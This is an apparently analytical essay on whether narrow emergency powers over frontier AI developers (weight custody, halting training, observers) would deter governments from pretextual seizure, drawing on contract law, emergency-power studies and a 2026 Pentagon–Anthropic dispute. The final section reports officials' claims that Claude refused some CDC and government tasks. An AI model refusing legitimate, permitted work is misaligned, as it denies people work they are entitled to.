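# Narrow emergency powers over frontier AI developers as a guard against political seizure

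## Step-in powers, pretext and what a frontier AI developer holds

A step-in power legally allows the state to intervene in a private firm's activity once a condition named in the law is met. Some governments already have such powers over water, electricity and rail companies. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed similar ones for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters argue that the state should have the power in advance because an AI emergency might leave no time to pass a new law.

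A government could falsely declare a developer's model dangerous as a pretext for taking over the developer. One proposed safeguard is to keep the emergency power narrow. The state could take custody of a model, stop a training run or put observers on the company's premises, but it could not own or run the company, so an official who faked an emergency would gain little. No study has tested this idea on AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from analogies with emergency law, nationalizations and state interventions in banks and energy firms, and only a few events of 2026 bear directly on AI developers.

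### Step-in rights in ordinary contracts

The term "step-in rights" is common in project finance. Lenders often finance a toll road or a hospital by lending to a company that exists only to build and run it, and they expect to be repaid from the project's income. If the company performs badly, the public authority can end the contract, which also ends that income. So lenders ask for step-in rights, which the World Bank's *Lender Protections and Government Support in PPPs* defines as a right to take the company's place in the contract and control the project while the company is failing (PPPs are public-private partnerships). The public authority signs a separate contract with the lenders, called a direct agreement. According to the Global Infrastructure Hub, the authority promises in this agreement not to end the project contract until the lenders, or someone they nominate, have had a chance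 to fix the problems.

Public bodies that outsource services write similar rights into their contracts. The Australian Department of Finance's *Step-in Rights* is a model clause for government contracts. If the supplier defaults and the customer thinks it must step in to keep the service going, the customer sends a written notice listing the services it will take over. From that date the supplier is no longer responsible for those services and the customer no longer pays for them. The customer can do the work itself or bring in someone else, and the supplier has to help. Once the customer reasonably believes that the supplier can provide the services again, it sends a second notice and the supplier takes the work back.

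The UK Government's *Model Services Contract* (2023) requires more paperwork. The notice must state what the authority wants to do, which event justifies it, when it will start and how long it should take. Before leaving, the authority serves a "step-out notice", and at least 20 working days before the handover the supplier writes a plan for resuming the service. The template also has a milder tool, a "remedial adviser" who watches the supplier's staff at work, gathers information and reports to the authority. This is much like the role of an observer inside an AI company, who would have a right to see and report but not to decide. But the adviser may also take "any other steps" that the authority reasonably considers necessary. A power stays narrow only if its drafters write a closed list of permitted remedies, with no general clause that allows others.

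Under all of these arrangements the contractor keeps its shares and its other business, and it normally gets the work back. The UK Government's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress*, guidance on privately financed public buildings and services, says that authorities often do not step in, because doing so exposes them to greater risk or because the lenders' rights rank ahead of theirs. This is a small piece of evidence for the idea behind narrow powers, that people tend not to use a right that brings burdens and no reward. The analogy is loose, because a council gains nothing by taking over a failing cleaning contract, while an official who takes over an AI developer might gain a great deal.

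In the statutory version, the legislature writes the trigger (the condition that must hold before the state may act) and the remedies (what the state may then do or order), and the firm has to comply even though it has not agreed to them. The World Bank notes that in England and Wales the state can take over a water, power or rail company before it becomes insolvent. For AI, a bill in the US House of Representatives would let regulators weaken a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on how severe the threat is, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. In Britain, Computer Weekly reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency.

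### What a developer has that an official might want

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer sets through training. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, and a program measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The bill text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations of training.

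During a training run, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model, and a run that stops can usually restart from the latest one. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. It requires the weights, fairly standard software and enough chips, but not the people who trained the model. Weights are the easiest of a developer's possessions to take, because they can be copied without removing the original, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

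The other assets are harder to take away. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, gives the best account of why. Computing capacity includes chips, buildings, land, grid connections and gas turbines. A government could seize a working data centre and give it to a different company within weeks, if that company knew how to use it. Training methods include datasets, training routines, details of the model's design and the tests that developers use to measure progress. These are files too, but a rival may struggle to use a method built around a different design.

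Much of a developer's most valuable knowledge exists only in its researchers' heads, and a chief executive appointed by the government could not make them stay or work hard. California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move to a competitor at will. jhallard estimates that a model the government extracts from an unwilling developer would stop being a frontier model within a quarter, and within a year might be behind what capable hobbyists can run at home. These are an insider's judgements, made as part of a thought experiment, and no one has measured them. jhallard also concedes that they will hold only for a limited time, because every leading developer is trying to automate its own research. A government could manage a company that depends on 15 executives and a set of automated systems much more easily than one that depends on 200 researchers who can leave, so the value of controlling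 a developer may well rise.

The last major asset is customer access, which may tempt a politician most and is easy to overlook if one thinks of the company as only chips and model weights. Customers bring revenue, and their use of the product provides data for training the next model. A developer also decides who may use its models, which requests the models refuse and how long it keeps conversations.

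The prize is everything an official stands to gain from using a power, whether assets, revenue, information, leverage or harm to an opponent. For a frontier developer, the prize is large even in money alone. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's target valuation for its stock market listing is $1.4 trillion.

### From observer to owner

Governments can involve themselves in a company in many ways without taking it over. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts the options for AI into thirteen sets of levers, from routine monitoring to a complete buyout. It mainly argues that the US government will combine the lesser ones and treat full nationalization as a last resort. The table reduces the range to five steps. All the examples except custody come from the essay.

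| Form of involvement | What the state may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Place people in the firm who see and report | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Order | Forbid or require a specific act | The US moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) |
| Custody | Hold an asset, such as a copy of the weights, without running the firm | Sealed storage of model weights, so far a proposal |
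| Management control | Fill board seats, appoint executives, direct what the firm builds and sells | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Ownership | Buy some or all of the shares | Conrail, 1976; General Motors, 2009 |

The steps do not correspond neatly to how much they harm a firm. An order shutting down a company's main product could hurt it far more than a government buying a tenth of its shares and remaining a passive shareholder.

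The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, describes a similar range as a sequence in time. The first stage is visibility, through reporting rules, model evaluations and notice of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, where the government has a say over certain releases and who gets access. The third is operational integration, with classified projects and government priority over a developer's capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis hits. According to the essay, the United States will probably move along this path mostly through improvised responses to crises, and less through legislation. If that is right, the legal definition of an emergency matters more than any general policy on AI.

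Both essays are forecasts, but a reader who doubts them can still accept the distinction they rest on, between control and ownership. A government that can veto releases, or has its own people on the board, can steer a company without holding any shares. Lawyers would call this operational control, meaning the power to direct what the firm builds, runs, sells or permits, whoever owns it. A law that banned state ownership but didn't address operational control would still let a government get most of what it could gain politically from seizing the company.

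Government ownership remains possible. The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including company stock, if it pays just compensation, and Porcaro warns that the price could be far below what investors expect. The Cairo Review reports that in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI developers. By November Washington held stakes in 40 companies, which Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes as bids for control with no exit strategy. A step-in clause, by contrast, provides for a notice that ends the intervention as well as one that starts it.

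### What Washington can already do

US officials have four main tools for acting against a developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed most of them in 2024.

- The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and demand information from industry in the interests of national defense.
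- Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before foreign nationals get access to certain software or data, and the department used them in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring an emergency that arises largely abroad, investigate or block transactions that involve foreign countries or nationals.
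- Procurement exclusion is a refusal to buy from a firm, as when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026 and, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), effectively blacklisted it.

Congress wrote none of these laws with AI developers in mind, and they fit poorly. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, if a president tried to use existing law to make government review of new models compulsory, courts would probably reject the emergency economic powers as a basis, and the Defense Production Act would be shaky too. This weakness gives some protection against abuse, because a company can argue in court that the government has stretched an old statute. A new law written for AI emergencies would take that argument away, at least for the remedies it allows. Even a narrow power has this drawback, which is one reason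 its list of remedies needs so much care.

### Pretext, and the proposal

Pretextual use means invoking a power for a stated reason that is not the real one. Suppose a president is four months from an election, and a popular AI assistant keeps giving accurate but unflattering answers about a scandal in the president's party. The president announces that foreign hackers have been using the assistant to attack hospitals, declares an emergency and appoints a manager to run the company until the danger passes. There were a few attempted attacks, none serious. Within a week, the manager has changed how the assistant answers political questions and asked for records of certain users' conversations.

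The attempted attacks in this invented case are real, and real threats typically make pretext hard to prove. An official acting on a pretext needs only a plausible danger and a different motive. Safeguards against honest mistakes, such as better evidence or a second opinion, may do nothing to stop an official who already knows that the danger is small.

The proposal limits the powers an official gets from an emergency, whatever the official's motives. The law would let the government do only three things to a frontier developer in an emergency: put its model weights into custody, halt a specified training run, and place observers on site. The government could not own the company, appoint its managers or tell it what its models should say. The president in the example could lock up a copy of the weights, stop the company's next model and send in observers, but the assistant would go on answering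 questions about the scandal. The president might still gain something, because a halted training run can be very expensive for a company, and the threat of one might be enough to make its executives more accommodating.

Whether such a law would deter abuse depends on how much an abusive government could still gain through the three remaining remedies. The law might also leave the government too little power in a real emergency. Some dangers might require changing a model already in use or overruling managers who are themselves the problem, and the closed list allows neither.

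## Why a smaller power might be abused less often

The proposal to limit emergency remedies depends on the claim that officials declare false emergencies when they stand to gain from them, and that they gain less when the law gives them less power. The reasoning has four steps.

1. Officials weigh what they would gain from a power against what using it would cost them.
2. Part of the gain is whatever the remedy gives them.
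3. Narrow remedies give them less than a seizure would.
4. Some false emergencies that would be worth declaring under a broad power are therefore not worth declaring under a narrow one.

Even if every step of this argument is right, officials might abuse a narrow power at least as often overall as a broad one, because a narrow power may also be easier to use and harder to overturn.

### The arithmetic of a false emergency

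Suppose that seizing a developer is worth 100 to an official, in arbitrary units. Courts or the legislature might undo the seizure, and the official thinks it has a 0.5 chance of standing. Declaring the emergency also brings lost votes, angry allies and bad press, a loss of 30 whether or not the seizure stands. The expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50, or 20 after subtracting the loss, so the official declares the emergency.

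Suppose the law allows only a narrow power worth 20, and nothing else changes. The expected gain falls to 10 but the downside is still 30, so the official would lose 20 by declaring a false emergency and does not declare one. This is the result the proposal's supporters hope for.

But other things would probably change. A judge who would strike down a takeover might allow a temporary halt to one training run. Shareholders keep their shares, customers may notice nothing, and newspapers have less to report. Suppose a narrow order has a 0.9 chance of standing and the official loses only 10 by issuing it. The expected gain is 18, which leaves a net gain of 8, so the official acts after all.

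| Power | Worth to the official | Chance of standing | Political cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full seizure | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | +20 |
| Narrow power, same terms | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | −20 |
| Narrow power, easier to defend | 20 | 0.9 | 10 | +8 |

The net rises by 28 between the second row and the third. Of this, 8 comes from the order's better chance of being upheld in court and 20 from the smaller political penalty. With these numbers, a legislature that wants to prevent abuse should worry more about narrow orders becoming politically easy to issue than about judges upholding them.

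The official breaks even when the prize equals the political damage divided by the chance that the abuse stands. On the original terms the break-even prize is 60, so cutting the prize from 100 to 20 deters the official. On the easier terms it is about 11, so a prize of 20 is still too tempting.

The proposal may therefore reduce the damage from each abuse without reducing the number of abuses. If the harm to the public equals what the official takes, an attempted seizure does 50 units of harm on average and an easily defended narrow order does 18. The narrow power does much less harm if the official acts once either way, but slightly more if the official uses it three times as often, since three orders do 54 units. This could happen, because an official can seize a company only once but can repeatedly halt training runs at several companies.

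Many small abuses may be better than one big one, even if the total harm is the same, because small abuses are usually easier to undo. A company can usually resume a halted training run, but a government that uses a captured AI company to help it win an election may never have to give the company back.

The example treats the chance of standing as fixed. In what economists call contest models, it depends on how hard each side fights. In a standard version, which Gordon Tullock introduced, two sides spend money or effort to win a prize, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth the same to both, each does best by spending a quarter of its value. Each side therefore spends more when the prize is larger, 25 for a prize of 100 but only 5 for a prize of 20.

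When both sides have equal stakes, a smaller prize doesn't change who wins, because both reduce their effort equally. When the stakes differ, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined stakes. If an order is worth 20 to the official, the official wins 80% of the time when the company would lose only 5, because the company barely resists, but 20% of the time when the company would lose 80. So the narrow remedies that hurt a company least may be the easiest for an official to misuse, which is one way to get the third row of the table.

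### Whether officials count the cost

For *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist incidents, and less likely in an election year. Bjørnskov and Voigt suppose that governments think emergencies are unpopular. If so, a president four months from an election might hesitate to fake one. But voters might object much less to an order against an AI company than to a state of emergency that restricts their own lives.

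Using sweeping emergency powers can also lead to a loss of authority later. All fifty US governors used such powers during the Covid pandemic, and *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab 2026) recounts how many state legislatures responded by taking away authority that governors had built up over generations. Schwab thinks the legislatures went too far. Some of the governors who lose power this way will be successors who did nothing to provoke it, and an official near the end of a term has little reason to consider their loss.

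US presidents are a harder case for a theory that explains abuse by what a leader stands to gain and lose. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), the powers that Congress gives presidents in a national emergency are potent, yet presidents abused them surprisingly little before 2019, apart from those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Presidents may have feared the political consequences, or they may have thought that faking an emergency was wrong. In either case, the size of the potential gain alone does not predict abuse.

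The same history is also a reason to keep powers small. If presidents' restraint protected the public, it did so only while it lasted, and the laws remained afterwards. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many US emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" that the executive can use at will. The abstract of their chapter appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

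Legislatures can also make emergencies harder to declare, for example by requiring a vote or limiting the grounds for a declaration. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018) found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where the constitution made declaring easy, but not more over political turmoil. One would most suspect a pretext in declarations over political turmoil, so this is discouraging for anyone who relies on procedure alone. But their *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022) found that mostly autocratic governments did use emergency provisions more when declaring was politically easy.

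### Whether governments use bigger powers more often

The closest test of whether governments declare more emergencies when doing so gives them more power comes from the first months of Covid. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. The virus reached almost every country at about the same time, so researchers could compare how governments with different constitutions reacted to a similar threat.

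Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, scored each constitution's emergency provisions on two scales from 0 to 1. One measures how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution accepts. The other measures the powers the executive then gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, expropriating property and censoring the media. They followed 158 countries day by day, dropping each one after it declared an emergency, and estimated what made a declaration more likely on a given day. They controlled for infections, income, population, hospital beds, press freedom, democracy and the rule of law.

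Governments that stood to gain more power from declaring an emergency were more likely to declare one. This effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (coefficient 8.1, standard error 2.0). Moving a tenth of the way up the scale of executive gains multiplies the odds of a declaration on any given day by about 2.3. Ease of declaring made no clear difference (coefficient 3.5, standard error 3.3). Among the 95 democracies alone, the effect of executive gains was, if anything, larger.

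The argument for narrow powers predicts this, but the raw figures fit it less clearly. Bjørnskov and Voigt also report the share of governments that declared an emergency. They split countries at the median by how much power an emergency gives the executive and by how far the executive can already make law by decree, without parliament.

| Type of country | Emergency gives the executive less | Emergency gives the executive more |
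|---|---|---|
| Democracies, weak decree powers | 79% | 79% |
| Democracies, strong decree powers | 41% | 60% |
| Autocracies, weak decree powers | 18% | 57% |
| Autocracies, strong decree powers | 45% | 20% |

Governments with more to gain declared emergencies more often in two of the four groups, equally often in the third, and less often in the fourth. These shares are not adjusted for infections or other factors, so they can differ from the main estimate without contradicting it, but they make the effect look less universal.

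Bjørnskov and Voigt also overstate one conclusion. They write that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant to whether governments declared an emergency, but in their own estimates more infections made a declaration significantly more likely. Governments seem to have responded both to the danger and to the powers a declaration would give them.

The study counts declarations, but a declaration over Covid was not false just because the government gained from it. What governments did next is slightly better evidence of motive. Bjørnskov and Voigt collected 132 events in which governments acted against journalists, such as arrests and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such actions than those that had not. But among autocracies, 52% of those whose constitutions offer large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with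 16% of those whose constitutions offer small ones. In the Muslim-majority countries too, governments increased repression more after terrorist attacks where the constitution gave them more discretion. So larger powers may be associated with worse conduct as well as more frequent use, at least under autocrats.

Larger powers did not clearly bring better protection either. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that, in their earlier work on natural disasters, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power, even when the disasters affected the same number of people. They suspect that governments used the powers for their own advantage. But countries with such constitutions may also happen to have governments that are bad at disaster relief.

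### What these correlations can show

A long tradition of powerful presidents could lead a country both to write generous emergency provisions and to declare emergencies readily, even if the provisions themselves have no effect. In the Covid study, the constitutions were in place before the virus, so the declarations cannot have caused the provisions. The study's controls for democracy, press freedom and the rule of law account for some of the differences between countries, but not for political habits that no index measures.

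The scale also adds several powers together. An AI emergency law would not let the government dissolve parliament or censor newspapers. The relevant part of the scale is the power to expropriate, and the Covid study has no separate estimate for it. The study also includes no observed case of a country cutting its emergency powers and then declaring fewer emergencies, which would be much better evidence for what a legislature should expect from a narrow law.

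*Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025), a study of counterterrorist laws, points the other way. It found that terrorist attacks themselves drove how governments responded, and that legislation and constitutional constraints did not. When the public is frightened enough, the details of the law may hardly matter. The Covid result still gives the argument some support. If governments with little to gain had declared emergencies as readily as those with a lot to gain, that would have seriously weakened the idea that the size of the gain matters.

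### Oil prices and nationalizations

When the world price of oil rises, seizing an oil company becomes more valuable to a government, even if the country's laws have not changed. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

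They describe an earlier version of the work, covering 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002, on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. They ask why governments nationalize oil companies at all. Private companies usually run the fields more efficiently than the state, so a government should do better by leaving them in place and raising taxes when the price goes up. But the government is both a party to the contract and the only body that can enforce it, so the company has no one to appeal to if the government breaks its promise. The contract lasts only while the government values the company's future efficiency more than what it could take today, and a price boom can make the immediate gain larger than the value of that efficiency.

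Guriev and his colleagues tested this using every expropriation of a foreign-owned oil producer in the period. They compared the oil price with its long-run trend, and measured institutions by the constraints on the executive and by the level of democracy. High prices and weak institutions both made expropriation more likely. The results held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Venezuela can't explain them.

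The price finding is weaker than the count of 73 cases suggests. Every country faces roughly the same world oil price, and most of the nationalizations happened in the 1970s, when that price was exceptionally high. The finding therefore rests on essentially one great boom, and other things that happened during it may also have contributed. Mahdavi (2014) argues that nationalizing becomes much less costly for a government as more other countries do it. High oil prices may therefore have helped start a wave of nationalizations that kept going because each one lowered the cost of the next. In the worked example's terms, the 1970s may have both raised the prize and lowered the political cost.

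The analogy is even looser for AI developers, because the oil governments took the companies openly and did not need to fake an emergency. An oil field also stays valuable after its owner leaves, while a seized AI company would quickly lose value if jhallard is right about how fast its model would fall behind. That loss might not deter an official who wants the company for an election in two months.

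### How much less a narrow remedy gives

Two cases from the oil industry also cast doubt on the claim that narrow remedies hand governments less control. In December 2006 Royal Dutch Shell had to sell 50% plus one share of Sakhalin-2, a Russian oil field, to the state gas company Gazprom. According to the VoxEU article, this followed a state environmental agency's threat to withdraw the licence. In August 2007 Kazakhstan's government suspended the Italian company Eni's development of Kashagan, another large field, citing environmental violations.

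A power to withdraw a licence or suspend work does not include a right to any shares. Yet whatever the merits of the environmental complaints, the Russian state ended up with a majority stake in a field it had not formally seized. The prize of a narrow power therefore includes whatever the firm will give up to end the threat. An official may also gain without acquiring anything, for example by damaging a political opponent's company. If a halt order nominally worth 20 can extract concessions worth 60, the law does little to reduce the prize.

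An official may also have other powers. In the worked example a seizure nets +20 and an easily defended narrow order nets +8, so an official who can choose between them will still seize the company. A narrow AI law reduces the prize only if it replaces the broader powers, or at least forbids their use for the same purpose. The Covid study suggests that governments do choose among their powers in this way. Those with extensive decree powers were less likely to declare an emergency when doing so gave them little extra power. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree alone.

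Officials can also break the law. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them (13%) as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate their constitutions. Unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve a declaration, perhaps because some governments ignore the extra requirement.

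A closed list of three remedies would be worth little if tight laws simply pushed officials into acting illegally. Evidence from the pandemic offers some reassurance. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that more permissive emergency provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful emergencies. But it also found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies during the pandemic, the reverse of the pattern in the larger set of declarations. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a democratic government will keep to the list just because it is the law.

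A closed list at least makes a breach easy to see. If the law allows only custody, a halt order and observers, and the president appoints a manager, people can tell that the order is unlawful without investigating the president's motives. This lowers the chance that a seizure stands. In the worked example, if that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the seizure nets −5 and the official leaves the company alone. This benefit does not depend on how small the official's lawful prize is.

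### Powers that create emergencies

The idea that emergency powers can produce emergencies is older than these studies. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In his concurrence in the case, *Youngstown*, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the framers of the US Constitution knew that emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation". He suspected they also thought emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

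Jackson's main example was Germany after the First World War. The Weimar constitution let the president suspend individual rights, without parliament's agreement, if public order was in serious danger. Jackson wrote that this power tempted every government, whatever its politics, and that governments used it more than 250 times in 13 years. Then Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all these rights, and no one restored them.

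This only partly supports the argument for narrow powers. The German power was very broad, but the president could also use it alone. Jackson compared it with France, where only parliament could grant emergency powers, and with Britain, where Parliament could dismiss the ministers who held them. He concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. Jackson's reasoning suggests that the first concern should be who decides that there is an emergency. Comparing three countries cannot show whether German governments would have been less tempted by a narrow power that the president alone controlled.

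Jackson does support defining emergency powers in statute. Congress had already passed many emergency laws that stayed dormant until a president needed them, and the Attorney General counted 99 in 1939. Jackson preferred such laws to an undefined presidential power because the public can know how far they reach and the people affected can learn their rights from them. A closed list of remedies follows the same reasoning.

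Jackson's worry is current again. Somin (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch complained in a recent speech of a situation in which "everything is an emergency". In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier argues that growing fears of catastrophic or even existential risks from AI threaten to normalize emergency powers, with state and federal officials using them before any actual emergency occurs. Frazier does take the possibility of a real AI emergency seriously, and an earlier article, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), discusses how state governments would continue to function after one.

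Frazier's claim is a prediction, and no one has measured whether AI fears have this effect. But normalization would change the arithmetic a great deal by lowering the political penalty for acting. If regular use cuts the penalty for a narrow order from 10 to 5, the official's net gain rises from 8 to 13, and the order is worth issuing for any prize above about 6. Habits formed with small orders could also carry over to bigger ones, since a public that has watched the government halt five training runs may be less shocked when it takes over a company.

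Frequent emergencies may also be harmful in themselves. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Troubled democracies probably declare more emergencies, so some of the erosion would have happened anyway. A national state of emergency is also much broader than an order against one company. Still, the finding is a reason to take small abuses seriously if the narrow law makes them common.

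Refusing to pass any AI emergency law might not prevent normalization. Washington imposed export controls on Fable 5 without one. Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2018 comparison found that countries without constitutional emergency provisions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them, usually under ordinary statutes.

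## Orders that punish or pressure without taking anything

An official who fakes an emergency may want to hurt or frighten an AI company rather than own it, and an order can do both without giving the state anything. This is the most serious objection to the idea that narrow powers offer little to someone who abuses them. Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 provide some direct evidence for it. The government took no assets from the company in either dispute, though people disagree about its motives in both.

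### Five kinds of gain

The prize of acting against a developer can include five kinds of gain:

- use of the model, for example for surveillance or propaganda
- revenue, from customers or from the value of the shares
- information, such as research results, users' conversations or plans for future products
- punishment, meaning harm to the company, which may satisfy a grudge and also warns other companies
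- leverage, meaning whatever the company concedes to end an order or avoid one

Pressure works best when an official only has to threaten a developer, without carrying out the harm that punishment requires. The official can make the threat by phone, which leaves no written order for a court to review.

The table compares a full takeover with the three narrow remedies. Sealed custody means holding the model weights so that neither the developer nor the state can run or copy them alone.

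| Power | Use of the model | Revenue | Information | Punishment | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed custody | No, if the seal holds | No | Little | Large if it removes the copies that serve customers, otherwise small | Depends on the harm threatened |
| Halt order | No | No | Little | Large | Large |
| Observers | No | No | Yes | Some, through leaks and disruption | Some, through what they learn |

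Narrow remedies remove most of what an official could gain from using the model or from its revenue. An official might still profit indirectly if an order drives one developer's customers to a rival that the official's friends own. But every narrow remedy leaves officials some room to punish or pressure a developer, and a halt order leaves a great deal.

These gains also make the courts a weaker deterrent. Suppose a halt order gives an official 20 units of punishment and 15 of leverage. With the original figures from the earlier worked example (a 0.5 chance that the order stands and a political cost of 30), the net gain is 0.5 × 35 − 30 = −12.5, and the official does nothing. That calculation assumes that losing in court wipes out the gain. But a company that has lost three months of training doesn't get them back by winning the case, and it may already have made concessions to restart the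 run. If the official keeps the full 35 whatever the court decides, the net gain is 35 − 30 = +5, and the official benefits from issuing the order. Judges can deter this kind of abuse only if they act before most of the harm is done.

### The supply chain designation

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, renamed the Department of War, prohibited, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

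Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

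Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two procurement statutes, known as 3252 and 4713, which let officials exclude risky suppliers from certain contracts. Neither gave him the power to ban all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and government lawyers later conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. The announcement still hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

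The government gained no use of Claude and no revenue from this, and it was preparing to give up a tool that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". If officials wanted something beyond security, it can only have been punishment or leverage.

The Pentagon justified its measures against Anthropic by saying it could not rely on the company in a war. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object during a battle. A developer trains values and refusals into its model, and outsiders can't easily inspect the result. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". Officials feared that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. They also noted that Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention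 in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Anthropic replied that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the military operation.

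On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that its security rationale appeared pretextual. Her evidence included the following:

- The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. An official wrote the four-page supporting memo on the first working day after Hegseth's announcement.
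- The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to a different official.
- Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a deal.
- The government first argued that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped the claim.

Lin thought the government was pursuing a private deal while publicly punishing the company, and would plausibly have signed the deal quietly once it had made an example of the company. Punishment and leverage can easily go together in this way. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, but she objected to everything it did beyond that.

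The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the section 4713 designation. They found ample support for the Pentagon's worry, because Claude had more than once refused government tasks and the argument over the military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. They rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

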